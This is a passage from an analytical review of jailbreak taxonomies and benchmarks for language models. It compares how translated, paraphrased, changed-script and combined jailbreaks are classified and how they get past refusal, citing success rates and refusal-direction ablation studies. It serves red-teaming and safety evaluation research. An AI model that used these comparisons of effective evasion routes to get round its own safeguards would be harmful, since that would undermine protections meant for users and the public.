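A paraphrase that keeps the meaning belongs to the Perturbation family, where it has two possible leaves. One is for rewording that an attacker does by hand for a particular prompt, and the other is for rewording that an automated process produces and that works across many prompts. This distinction makes the one-leaf rule hard to apply. Maple and colleagues want membership to depend only on what a labeller can observe in the prompt, but a labeller can't see whether a person or a program replaced the words, so the same sentence could go into either leaf.

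Translation is harder to place, because the document is inconsistent about it. The statement of scope excludes "multilingual or cross-lingual attacks" and leaves them to future versions. But the document also lists translation, alongside encoding, among the main kinds of attack a scheme is required to cover, and the researchers say theirs meets that requirement. A longer list of exclusions, which includes multi-turn attacks and phishing, doesn't mention languages. I would go by the statement of scope, since it is the only passage that addresses the question directly, and conclude that a translated jailbreak has no leaf in the classification.

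The exclusion was new. According to MLCommons, the earlier v0.5 benchmark included cross-language attacks, and its description of the attack generator lists translation as one way to turn a single request into several attack prompts.

Mixed-language prompts fall under the same exclusion. A change of script is less clear-cut. Swapping a few letters for look-alikes from another alphabet is a character-level edit, which counts as perturbation, while invisible characters and Base64 count as encoding. Hindi in Latin letters probably falls under the exclusion too, because some people type that way every day without meaning to disguise or encode anything. A labeller who saw it only as an unusual representation of Hindi could still argue for Encoding Abuse.

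Other organisations separate these cases. In its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, lists translation into a low-resource language, mixing languages and changing the script as three distinct ways safeguards fail.

Variants of one technique stay in that technique's leaf of the classification. Maple and colleagues recommend making more than one variant where a technique can take different forms, as long as the variants don't change what the category means. MLCommons adds that testers should document how they chose the variants, to avoid bias. If a test set includes ten paraphrases of a role-play prompt, they count as ten prompts but cover only one technique.

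### What the v1.0 benchmark covers

The classification was first used in full in October 2026, for the v1.0 benchmark. Maple and colleagues selected 264 requests across eleven kinds of harm and sent them to eight models with downloadable weights, first in plain form and then transformed by jailbreak attacks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

The researchers implemented twelve attacks and assigned each to one leaf according to its dominant mechanism. They claim to cover every category but not every leaf, since twelve attacks can fill at most twelve of the seventeen leaves. The published results omit the attack in the category "Content Framing & Deception" because the automated judge couldn't handle it, which leaves eleven attacks in seven categories. MLCommons keeps the attacks' identities secret so that developers can't train against them. As a result, outsiders can't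 check the placements or find out whether any attack involves translation.

The researchers tried each attack's documented settings on about fifteen other requests and three models, and kept the settings that succeeded most often. The benchmark therefore measures strong examples of each technique, and its results don't show how well a typical paraphrase would do.

The rate of unsafe responses varied widely by category. It was 35.7% for role-play and templates, and 32.8% for "wrappers", which put the request inside a structured format. For encoding, direct orders to ignore the rules, and both categories of perturbation, it was between 12.0% and 14.9%, hardly above the rate for plain requests. This suggests that changing only the surface of a request has little effect, although the perturbation categories also include typos and automatically discovered trigger phrases.

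These gaps show why the treatment of variants matters. Each of the eleven attacks contributes about equally to the average. Suppose MLCommons had also entered a paraphrase and three translations of a role-play attack as four more attacks, and each had succeeded 35.7% of the time. The average would become

(11 × 18.65 + 4 × 35.7) / 15 = 23.2%

The models would look noticeably weaker without the benchmark having tested any new technique.

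The absolute rates need caution, however. Measured against human labels, the judge labeled 16.4% of unsafe responses safe and 37.9% of safe responses unsafe. The second error rate can't apply to the whole benchmark, because the judge would then have labeled at least 37.9% of responses unsafe even if all of them were safe, and the reported figure is 18.65%. The responses in the comparison were presumably harder to judge than most, so we don't know how large the error in the published rates is. The gap between 35.7% and 14.9% is probably real, but I wouldn't read anything into the differences among the lower categories.

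### The same prompts in a seven-family scheme

Giarrusso and colleagues also sort techniques by how they work, but into seven families: impersonation and fiction, privilege escalation, persuasion, cognitive overload, encoding and obfuscation, conflicting goals, and data poisoning. They divide persuasion, which has no family of its own in Jailbreak 0.7, into six types, including appeals to authority and claims of urgency.

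The two schemes classify paraphrase differently. Maple and colleagues put a harmful request reworded with synonyms under Perturbation, and the same request in Base64 under Encoding Abuse. Giarrusso and colleagues put both under encoding and obfuscation, which they define as distorting the surface of a request to move it away from the examples used in safety training. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, also puts synonyms and Base64 in one category, along with foreign languages. A bounty programme that paid once per family would pay for two attacks under Maple and colleagues' scheme, Jailbreak 0.7, and for one under either of the others.

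The five versions of the role-play prompt come out as follows when I apply the published definitions to them:

| Version | Maple and colleagues | Giarrusso and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| English original | Role-play | Role-play |
| English paraphrase | Role-play | Role-play |
| French | Outside the scope | Role-play |
| Zulu | Outside the scope | Role-play and low-resource language |
| Hindi in Latin letters | Probably outside the scope | Role-play and alternative script |

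Under Jailbreak 0.7, the two English versions are one attack and the other three don't count. A tester who ignored the exclusion and classified only by dominant technique would probably file all five under role-play. In the seven-family scheme, all five share a technique, but they receive three different sets of labels. Merging the labels into families leaves two sets, because low-resource languages and alternative scripts belong to the same family.

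The paraphrase gets no label of its own in either column because being a paraphrase is a relation between two prompts. Someone who sees only the second prompt finds ordinary English and a role-play, with nothing to show that an earlier version exists. Any scheme of this kind has the same problem. Giarrusso and colleagues label paraphrase "semantic rewriting", which makes sense when the labeller can compare a prompt with the plain request and see that the attacker has avoided the obvious words. The label doesn't identify a reworded copy of somebody else's jailbreak.

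French is hard to classify for a different reason. The definition in the seven-family scheme mentions low-resource languages, which French isn't, so I gave it no second label. The students' conversations support this choice. They wrote mostly in Italian, to a model trained on Italian and English, yet only 139 of the 1,364 conversations carry any label from the encoding family. The researchers evidently didn't treat Italian as a technique. Whether a language counts as a technique depends on the model, so a classification that ignores the model can't fully settle the question.

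### A role-play in Zulu

The Zulu version combines two techniques, and the one-leaf rule requires a labeller to pick the dominant one. A labeller can't tell which that is from the text alone. Suppose one model answers 3% of the requests in plain English, 5% with an English role-play, 30% in plain Zulu and 32% with a Zulu role-play. Nearly all the effect comes from the language. Another model might answer 3%, 30%, 5% and 32% in the same four conditions, so that nearly all the effect comes from the role-play. The Zulu role-play prompt and its success rate are the same in both cases, but the dominant technique is different.

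Maple and colleagues' current scheme leaves out the hardest combinations, which are prompts where no single technique clearly dominates. This keeps the categories clean, but it is a serious drawback because combinations are common. *AI Security Leaderboard* describes attackers as usually combining several techniques in a jailbreak, and most of the conversations from Rome have more than one label.

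*JailBound* (2026) has a category for "Compositional / Hybrid Attacks", which lets it give each prompt one label without discarding anything. But the prompts in this category can have little in common. A role-play in Zulu and an encoded prompt with an appeal to authority would both be hybrids, and a tester who counts prompts with the same technique as the same attack would have to call them duplicates.

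Allowing several labels per prompt keeps more information. In Giarrusso and colleagues' data, the most effective pair of techniques was forcing the opening of the model's answer and mixing a legitimate goal with a harmful one. That pair succeeded in 6 of 20 conversations, compared with 185 of 1,364 overall. The sample is small, but a scheme with one label per prompt couldn't have shown the pattern.

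The fullest version of this approach comes from research on prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides the instructions of an application that uses a language model. In *SoK: PIAtlas*, Damianakis and Psounis divide such a text into six parts that an attacker can change independently:

- the instruction itself
- its apparent source
- how legible it is
- the reason to comply
- the situation the model is supposedly in
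- the form of the response

Translation and rewording are separate techniques that both change the legibility, while a persona changes the situation. Two texts with the same request and the same route to the model have the same construction only if all six parts match. An English role-play and its Zulu translation would therefore be different attacks, because they differ in legibility.

Requiring a perfect match would make a great many prompts count as new. Even if a tester records only whether an attacker has changed each of the six parts, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations, and the scheme has 34 techniques below that level. The labels are more useful for describing attacks than for deciding whether two are the same, and they also let a tester measure how far two attacks overlap.

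I think the most practical solution for translated jailbreaks is to record language and script separately from technique. Maple and colleagues already classify the kind of harm separately from the kind of attack, and language could be a third, independent entry. The benchmark could then report the five versions as one technique in four languages, and no labeller would have to guess whether Zulu or the role-play dominated.

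### A paraphrase that adds an argument

In another difficult case, someone paraphrases the English role-play prompt and also makes the character a safety inspector who needs the answer tonight to prevent an accident. The request is the same, and much of the wording may be too, so an embedding comparison might well score the new prompt as a near-copy. But the new version gives the model a reason to comply, which the original didn't.

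I would count this as a new technique, and the definitions in all three schemes support that. Maple and colleagues define a perturbation as a change in how the attacker expresses a request that keeps its meaning and involves no large-scale reframing. The inspector's story fits better under their category for framing a harmful request with a harmless context. In the seven-family scheme, the prompt gains a persuasion label, and in PIAtlas it changes the reason to comply. Jailbreak 0.7's exclusion of social engineering covers attacks that depend on deceiving people, such as phishing, so it wouldn't remove a prompt that tries to persuade the model.

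The one-leaf rule can still hide the addition. If the labeller judges role-play still dominant, the new prompt goes in the same leaf as the original and the count doesn't change. If the labeller judges the inspector's story dominant, the prompt goes in another leaf and counts as new. Two careful people could disagree, particularly when the addition is as short as a single clause about a deadline, which is already a claim of urgency.

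Automated paraphrasing makes such cases likely, because a model that rewrites thousands of prompts may add a polite explanation or a sympathetic purpose without being asked. A tester can check for this by comparing the paraphrase with its source and listing whatever appears only in the paraphrase, such as a new speaker, purpose or deadline. If nothing on the list could make the target model more likely to answer, the paraphrase is only a rewrite. This comparison is easier than classifying the paraphrase alone, and it catches additions that a similarity score would miss.

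### Labels describe the prompt, not the failure

The main objection to this approach is that a label describes what the attacker wrote, whereas the developer wants to know what went wrong in the model. Maple and colleagues call their categories mechanisms and define them by how prompts get past safeguards, but membership "depends solely on the observable properties of the prompt". Labelling prompts this way therefore can't provide the explanation that the word "mechanism" implies.

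In the v1.0 benchmark, three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe responses to the attacks than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may have failed to understand the transformed prompts, the judge may have failed to understand the responses, or the models may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused them. The results don't distinguish between these explanations. The low success rate for encoding is also ambiguous. A weak model may respond harmlessly to an encoded request because it can't decode it, while a stronger one decodes it and either refuses or complies, depending on its safety training. All of these outcomes count towards the same category.

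One label can also cover different weaknesses. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) compared translation, mixed-language prompts, changes of script and other rewrites across 18 languages, and found that each had its own pattern of success. Classifying them all as "foreign language" would merge attacks that behave differently. The opposite error is to give one weakness two labels. Zulu and Base64, for example, may both work because safety training contained little of either. The wording of a prompt can't settle such cases, but evidence from the model's internal activations may help.

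The reply is that a benchmark needs labels that different people can reproduce, and the cause of a failure is a poor basis for them. In the Zulu role-play example, one model failed because of the language and the other because of the role-play. If testers classified by cause, the same prompt would belong to different categories for different models, and might change category whenever a developer retrained a model. Nobody could then compare this year's success rate for role-play with last year's, because the category would contain different prompts. A label based on the prompt's text can be fixed before testing and stays the same afterwards. For the same reason, Maple and colleagues want to add new leaves for new kinds of attack without moving the old prompts.

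I find this convincing for benchmarks, provided that people reproduce the labels. There is little evidence on whether they do. Nine reviewers for the v1.0 benchmark agreed well on whether 40 responses were unsafe, with a reliability score of 0.88, but that doesn't show they would agree on which leaf a prompt belongs in. Giarrusso and colleagues asked GPT-5, by now an old model, to name the techniques in 91 successful conversations. It found on average 22% of the family-level labels that people had assigned, and 26% when its instructions included the classification. *SoK: PIAtlas* has more encouraging results. Damianakis and Psounis instructed an encoder to represent how a prompt was built instead of the request it contained, and then grouped the prompts by similarity. The groups' agreement with the written classification was about halfway between chance and perfect.

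The most direct test would be to give two people the same prompts and written definitions and measure how often they choose the same leaf. The prompts should include translations, combinations and paraphrases with added arguments, since agreement on plain role-play prompts would be easy. Even perfect agreement would only make the labels suitable for reporting coverage, because a shared label doesn't show that a fix for the English role-play will also stop the Zulu version.

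## Comparing what happens inside the model

Someone with access to a model's internals can measure how the model processes the English role-play and its Zulu translation before it answers, and so investigate whether both get past the safeguards in the same way. Outside researchers can do this only with open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers that make up the model.

### Activations and the refusal direction

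A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces an activation for every token, which is a list of numbers, often several thousand long. Activations are vectors, so researchers can average them, subtract one from another and measure the angles between them. Many studies read the activation at the end of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer.

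A linear probe is a classifier trained on a model's activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cut-off. If a probe separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, the activations contain information about harm in a simple form, but the model may not use that information. The usual measure of a probe's accuracy is its AUC, the probability that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

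Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, tested something that models do use. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a model and recorded the activations x at one layer and token position. The refusal direction r is the difference between the two averages:

r = mean of x over harmful prompts − mean of x over harmless prompts

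Suppose activations had only two numbers, with an average of (5, 2) for harmful prompts and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The difference between the averages is r = (4, 0), so only the first number separates the groups. Removing this direction from a new activation of (4, 7) leaves (0, 7). In real models, r differs by layer and position, and Arditi and colleagues kept the one that best controlled refusal in tests on other prompts.

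They did this for 13 open chat models. Removing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions. When the researchers added it, the models refused harmless ones too, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". These tests are causal because the researchers changed something inside the model and that changed its behaviour.

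### Moving the direction between languages

Arditi and colleagues derived their direction from English prompts. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether it also works in other languages. They used Google Translate to put the prompts into 13 other languages: German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Russian, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Thai and Yoruba. They tested models from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, giving each model 572 harmful prompts per language. An automated judge classified the answers after translation back into English.

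The researchers computed a direction from English prompts alone and removed it while the models processed prompts in the other languages, which raised compliance in every language. They repeated the test on three models with directions computed from German, Chinese and Thai, and compliance approached or exceeded 90% in the languages where the models had previously refused. Adding a direction lowered compliance. In Gemma 2 9B, adding the English direction reduced compliance to zero in most languages and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

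Refusal in French and English therefore seems to depend on much the same direction in these models. But even when two languages share a refusal mechanism, a model can comply with harmful prompts far more often in one than in the other. Without any intervention, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of the harmful prompts in English, 2.3% in French, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba.

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the model separates harmful prompts from harmless ones less clearly outside English. In English, the two kinds of prompt form distinct clusters of activations. In other languages the clusters are less distinct, and the harmful prompts that succeed lie between them. The researchers measured this with the silhouette score. For each prompt, it compares the average distance a to prompts in the same group with the average distance b to prompts in the other group:

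s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The average is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. In Llama it was 0.50 for English, 0.22 for German and 0.23 for Chinese.

However, the silhouette score is a poor guide to which languages a model is weak in. Yoruba scored 0.32 in Llama, higher than German, although Llama complied with 82.9% of the harmful prompts in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. Qwen2.5 7B shows the same reversal. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact group that is still poorly separated from the harmless ones. If so, the score alone can't show why a translated jailbreak works.

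### Recognising harm and triggering refusal

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to represent it as harmful and then turn that representation into a refusal. In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues distinguished these steps by reading activations at two positions: the last token of the user's instruction, and the last token of the whole input, after the fixed markers that separate the user's words from the model's answer.

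When the model mistakenly answered harmful prompts, its internal representations of them at the end of the instruction were close to those of harmful prompts it refused. At the end of the input, they were close to those of harmless prompts it answered. So the earlier position mostly reflects whether the request is harmful, and the later one mostly reflects whether the model will refuse.

Each position gives its own direction, and in Llama 2 the cosine between the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction is only about 0.1. To show that the directions also have different effects, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a request could cause harm and allowed it to answer only "Certainly" or "No". For a request about baking a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a dangerous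 request, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". The harmfulness direction therefore changes how the model classifies the request, while the refusal direction makes it more likely to answer with words of refusal, whatever the question is.

Two jailbreaks can therefore fail to trigger refusal for different reasons. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, compared successful prompts from three known techniques in Llama 3.1 8B. They measured how strongly each prompt activated the two directions before the model began to answer:

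| Technique | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Active | Suppressed |
| Repeated rewording by an automated attacker | Suppressed | Active |
| Request disguised as computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

If heavy rewording hides the harm while a persona leaves it visible, a heavily reworded English paraphrase of the role-play prompt could get past the model in a different way from the original. The measurements don't prove this, because they only show where successful prompts lie. The reworded prompts are also hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction, since these prompts succeeded while that direction was active.

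### Minionese: four rewrites in eighteen languages

To build Minionese, their benchmark of rewrites, Ifebi and colleagues started with 385 harmful English requests and made a harmless counterpart for each by replacing the harmful phrases. They grouped 18 languages into four tiers by the amount of training data available:

| Tier | Languages |
|---|---|
| 1 | English, Spanish, Chinese, German, French |
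| 2 | Arabic, Russian, Korean, Japanese |
| 3 | Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi, Swahili |
| 4 | Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní, Javanese |

They rewrote every request in four ways, starting with plain translation. For mixed-language prompts, they translated only the words that distinguish the harmful request from its harmless counterpart and left the rest in English. For a change of script, they translated the whole request and then respelled it, using Cyrillic letters for Romance languages such as French and Latin letters for the others. For round-trip translation, they translated the request from English into the other language, back into English, and into the other language again, which lets the wording drift. Including the harmless counterparts, this made 55,440 prompts.

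The researchers sent them to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The success rates show that a language's weakness to one rewrite says little about its weakness to another:

| Model and language | Plain translation | Other rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, Hindi | 15% | Round trip 48%, changed script 99% |
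| Aya, Korean | 14% | Round trip 51%, changed script 98% |
| Llama, Zulu | 97% | Mixed with English 85% |
| Llama, Yoruba | 100% | Mixed with English 82% |
| Qwen, Yoruba | 75% | Changed script 0% |

Plain translation mostly worked better in languages with less training data. Against Llama, its average success rate rose from about 8% in Tier 1 to over 70% in Tiers 3 and 4. The success rate of mixed-language prompts varied less between tiers. Changing the script worked best for well-resourced languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, such as Korean and Chinese, while French in Cyrillic letters had a success rate of 0%. Given these results, the Hindi role-play in Latin letters may exploit a weakness that the same prompt in Devanagari doesn't.

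The Yoruba result for Qwen looks suspicious. Yoruba normally uses Latin letters, so converting it to Latin letters should change little beyond its accents and special characters, but the success rate fell from 75% to 0%. Ifebi and colleagues treat this as part of a pattern that depends on script, but a fault in the conversion could also explain it. Oddly, they also classify 95% of Aya's Tier 4 results as predominantly complying, although plain translation succeeded only about 35% of the time in that tier. The large effects in Hindi and Korean are more convincing because the conversion did change the script in those languages.

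### Three proposed routes past refusal

Ifebi and colleagues also trained probes on the models' activations and compared the results across languages. In Tiers 1 to 3, the probes generally distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUC of at least 0.85, even in languages where the models often complied. For Yoruba and Zulu, the AUC approached chance in the late layers. The angle between each language's harmfulness directions and the English ones was 40 to 65 degrees in Tier 1 and close to 90 in Tier 4.

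From these results they propose three ways for a rewrite to escape refusal:

- **Too weak a signal.** The model represents the request as harmful, but the signal doesn't reach the level that triggers refusal. They consider this the main route for plain and round-trip translation in Tier 3.
- **Lost harm information.** The activations no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They propose this for Tier 4 languages, and for languages with non-Latin scripts written in Latin letters.
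- **Confused language identification.** A mixed-language prompt disrupts the way the model identifies which language it is handling, however well it represents the harm.

The evidence is much stronger for the first route than for the third. The probe, clustering and angle results come from plain translation, so they can't show what a change of script or a mixture of languages does inside the model. Ifebi and colleagues call the language-identification idea a hypothesis and leave the direct test to future work. They also acknowledge that the link between their internal measurements and the models' behaviour "remains correlational".

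The three models in the benchmark have only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models may handle unusual scripts better. Google Translate produced all the translations, so translation errors may explain some of the differences between languages. The automated judge was lenient and counted any coherent response that wasn't a refusal as a success.

### Does the harm signal survive the rewrite?

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) argue in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* that models still represent the harmfulness of low-resource-language prompts they fail to refuse. They tested 23 languages on three models, two of which also appear in the Minionese study. Refusal of harmful prompts fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones. But a harmfulness direction computed only from high-resource languages still separated harmful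 from harmless prompts in the other languages, with an AUC above 0.85 in most of them.

Low-resource prompts scored lower along this direction, so fewer reached the range associated with refusal. When the researchers added the direction to the activations, the model refused again in many cases, though they had to add more of it for low-resource languages. This is causal evidence for the "too weak a signal" route, including in languages where Ifebi and colleagues suspected the signal was lost completely.

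Both studies include Yoruba, and their results conflict. Ifebi and colleagues' probes were close to chance in the late layers, while even Aziz and colleagues' weakest results for low-resource languages were far above chance. The choice of layer may explain part of the difference. Aziz and colleagues used the layer where removing the direction reduced refusal most (layer 10 in Llama and layer 15 in Qwen). If the harm information is present there and fades in later layers, both results could be right.

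In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) found a similar gap between detecting harm and refusing in Sarvam-30B, a model built for Indian languages. The harmfulness directions for English and the Indian languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 in the middle of the network, and changing activations along them controlled refusal. But the change that produces the refusal was perpendicular to these directions and built up gradually as the model wrote its answer. Comparing two versions of a prompt only at its end could therefore miss the point where they diverge.

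*Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) tests whether models can still recover a request's meaning after a change of script. It covers Arabic in informal Latin spelling (Arabizi), Hindi in a standard Latin transcription, and English with digits in place of some letters. Bin Safi gave models a rewritten request and four similar meanings to choose from, then read their choice from the probabilities of the four answer letters. Since the models didn't have to answer the request, refusal couldn't affect the result.

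Qwen3 4B chose the right meaning in 78.5% of Arabizi trials, against 25% for guessing. When the four options were in English, so the model couldn't match words by sound, it still chose correctly 56.5% of the time. Yet it refused only 5% of harmful requests in Arabizi, compared with 94% in Arabic script. The model could often recover the meaning but didn't use it when answering freely. Most of its Arabizi answers were off-topic, so the low refusal rate doesn't mean it usually gave harmful help.

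This weakens the claim that a change of script destroys the meaning, but it doesn't refute Ifebi and colleagues' narrower claim about harm. A model may be able to match a sentence to its meaning when asked and still fail to represent the request as harmful when answering it.

### The same mechanism at what level?

Whether two versions of a jailbreak exploit the same mechanism depends on the level at which the mechanism is described. The English, French and Devanagari Hindi versions of a request probably share a mechanism at the level of the refusal direction, because removing one direction affects refusal in many languages. But versions that share this direction may still differ in which step fails. An English role-play might suppress refusal while leaving the harm signal strong, whereas a Zulu translation might weaken the harm signal. The refusal mechanism would be inactive in both cases,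 but a developer would have to fix a different problem in each.

Differences can also appear between techniques in a single language. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attack methods. For each of five open models, they trained probes to predict from a prompt's activations whether it would succeed. When the training data included every method, the best probes were over 80% accurate for three of the models and at least 70% accurate for the other two. When they left one method out of the training data and tested the probe on it, accuracy was often worse than guessing.

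The features that predict success for one technique often fail to predict it for another. Kirch and colleagues interpret this as evidence of different mechanisms, though they allow that their probes may have missed a universal feature. They also used the probes to push activations away from the patterns associated with successful jailbreaks. On plain harmful requests, the average compliance rate fell from 21.0% to 15.2% with a linear probe, and to 4.8% with a small neural network, which can learn curved boundaries between groups. Much of what matters for jailbreaks may therefore not lie along any single direction.

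The type of experiment can also change the answer. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts, including requests for help with crimes, questions too vague to answer, and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The cosines between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. But adding any of them had almost the same effect, making the model refuse both harmful and harmless prompts more often.

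After the direction for safety refusals was removed, the model refused far fewer harmful requests but still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts in the sets unrelated to safety. Removing directions thus revealed several mechanisms, which would have looked like one if directions had only been added. A claim that two jailbreaks are the same should therefore specify the model, the layer, the step that fails and the intervention used to test it.

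### Why similar activations aren't enough

As with embedding similarity, two versions can have similar activations simply because they make the same request. A French translation that succeeds and one that the model refuses may both have activations close to those of the English original. A rewrite can also change many activations that have nothing to do with refusal. Bin Safi found that a change of script altered the internal features of harmless requests as much as those of harmful ones.

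Similarity between whole models is causally linked to shared weaknesses. When researchers train one model to imitate another's answers to harmless questions, its activations become more similar to the other model's, and jailbreaks that work on it become more likely to work on the other model too. Role-play attacks also tend to carry over between models more often than ciphers do. But these findings are about whether one attack works on two models, so they can't show that two attacks on one model work in the same way.

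### Experiments that would support a claim of sameness

To test whether a model uses the same refusal mechanism for an original and its rewrite, a researcher can compute the refusal direction from originals and remove it while the model handles rewritten requests that it normally refuses. If the refusals disappear, and removing a random direction of the same size has no effect, the two share at least part of the mechanism. Bin Safi ran this test:

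| Model | Rewrite | Refusals tested | Refusals that became compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Arabic in Latin letters | 17 | 100% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Arabic in Latin letters | 29 | 72% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Arabic in Latin letters | 38 | 45% |
| Gemma 2 9B | English with digits | 41 | 29% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | English with digits | 46 | 0% |

Random directions changed none of these refusals. The results suggest that the Gemma models refuse Arabizi through the same mechanism as ordinary Arabic, but that Llama refuses English with digits through a different mechanism from ordinary English. So a model may use different mechanisms to refuse prompts in the same language, even when only the spelling differs.

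The exact percentages can vary widely between test setups, though. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the English direction ended only 26% of refusals in ordinary English when a model judged the answers, but 93.5% in another test that used a neighbouring layer and a word-based measure. A figure of 29% for a rewrite is therefore hard to interpret without a result for the original from the same layer and the same judge.

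This experiment also covers only the rewritten requests that the model still refused. It can't show how the other rewrites avoided refusal, which matters more when counting jailbreaks. Finding that out requires an intervention that makes the model refuse a successful rewrite. Adding a refusal direction isn't specific enough, because it can make the model refuse almost anything.

Bin Safi tried a more specific repair called activation patching, which involves recording an activation while the model processes the original request and inserting it while the model processes the rewrite. If refusal returns, the activation contains something that the rewrite had disrupted. But activations from an unrelated harmful request restored refusal about as well as those from the matching one. The patch probably supplied a general signal of harm or refusal, so its success doesn't show that the model had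 recovered the original request.

A better test for two successful versions would build on a measurement by Wang and colleagues. They subtracted the average activation of refused harmful prompts from that of harmful prompts that had escaped refusal. When they subtracted this difference from the activations of the escaped prompts, the model refused nearly all of them. To compare the English role-play with its Zulu translation, a researcher could compute the same difference between successful and failed English role-plays, then subtract it from the activations of successful Zulu ones. The researcher should then repeat the test from Zulu to English.

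If each correction worked about as well on the other version as on its own, that would support the claim that both versions escape in the same way at that layer. The corrections would also have to outperform a random change and the ordinary refusal direction at equal strength, and leave harmless role-plays in both languages unaffected. Failure would be harder to interpret because, as Kirch and colleagues' results suggest, the two versions might share a non-linear pattern that subtracting a single vector can't remove.

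## Comparing how models respond

Most people who count jailbreaks can only send prompts to the models they test and read the answers. They can still apply a simpler rule and count a rewrite as a new attack if models respond to it differently from the original. If the Zulu role-play gets answers to requests that the English one doesn't, it counts as new, however similar the two are in technique. A paraphrase that succeeds and fails on exactly the same requests as the original does not count as new.

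A difference in success rates isn't enough to apply this rule. The judge may have counted useless answers as successes, or the tester may have tried one version more often than the other. Two versions with equal success rates may also succeed on entirely different requests.

### Answers that only look like successes

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) showed how much a success rate can depend on the judge. The researchers ran eight attacks on three small open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B), using the same 50 AdvBench requests each time. In one attack, they translated each request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guaraní, translated the answers back into English, and kept the highest-scoring answer of the four.

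They scored the answers in three ways. Keyword matching counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success. A trained classifier estimates how risky an answer is. The third judge, Qwen3 30B, follows the written instructions of StrongREJECT, a benchmark that measures whether an answer would help the person asking. It decides whether the answer is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0), and rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is, each from 1 to 5:

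score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

A refusal scores 0, and a fully specific and convincing answer scores 1. The researchers counted scores above 0.5 as successes. Pooled over the three models, the success rates for three of the attacks and for the plain requests were as follows:

| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | StrongREJECT-style judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
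| Nested fiction | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation ranked first of the eight attacks when scored by keywords or by the classifier, but last when scored by the StrongREJECT-style judge. By that judge's scores, it did worse than sending the plain English request once, even though it had four attempts. The researchers read the 50 final answers from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. For example, when asked for a letter making false accusations to somebody's employer, the model returned a garbled sentence describing such a letter. It probably treated translation as the task.

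Nobody has compared this judge's verdicts with human labels, so the 2.7% isn't a reliable estimate of the true rate. The judge also isn't simply stricter than the others, since it found 56 successes for nested fiction where the classifier found none. The 31 translated-back answers are still enough to discredit the keyword score, which was 100% for translation on Vicuna.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate for Scots Gaelic against GPT-4 and got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers. They then compared automated judges with human labels on 1,361 answers, scored from 0 to 1. Keyword matching overstated success by 0.48 on average, while their own judge overstated it by 0.01.

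Researchers also found that jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse. To measure the model's ability separately from its willingness to answer, they tested 37 jailbreaks on harmful requests to a model without safety training and on harmless exam questions given to GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best avoided refusals tended to produce the worst answers. A translation can therefore lower the refusal rate while making the answers useless.

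StrongREJECT instructs its judge to treat an answer with no relevant content as a refusal. That makes sense when measuring harm, but it is a drawback when comparing versions of a prompt, because a model that refused a Zulu prompt and one that misread it both score 0. A tester who wants to know how the responses differ has to record misreadings separately.

Bin Safi sorted 12,000 answers from ten open models by how they responded. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 93.2% in Arabic script to 25.4% in Arabizi, replaced mostly by off-topic answers, which rose from 1.2% to 64.2%. On-topic answers fell slightly, from 5.6% to 5.0%. Across all the scripts in the study, a second judge found specific, usable harmful content in only 116 answers, or 1.0%.

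### Judges that read some languages badly

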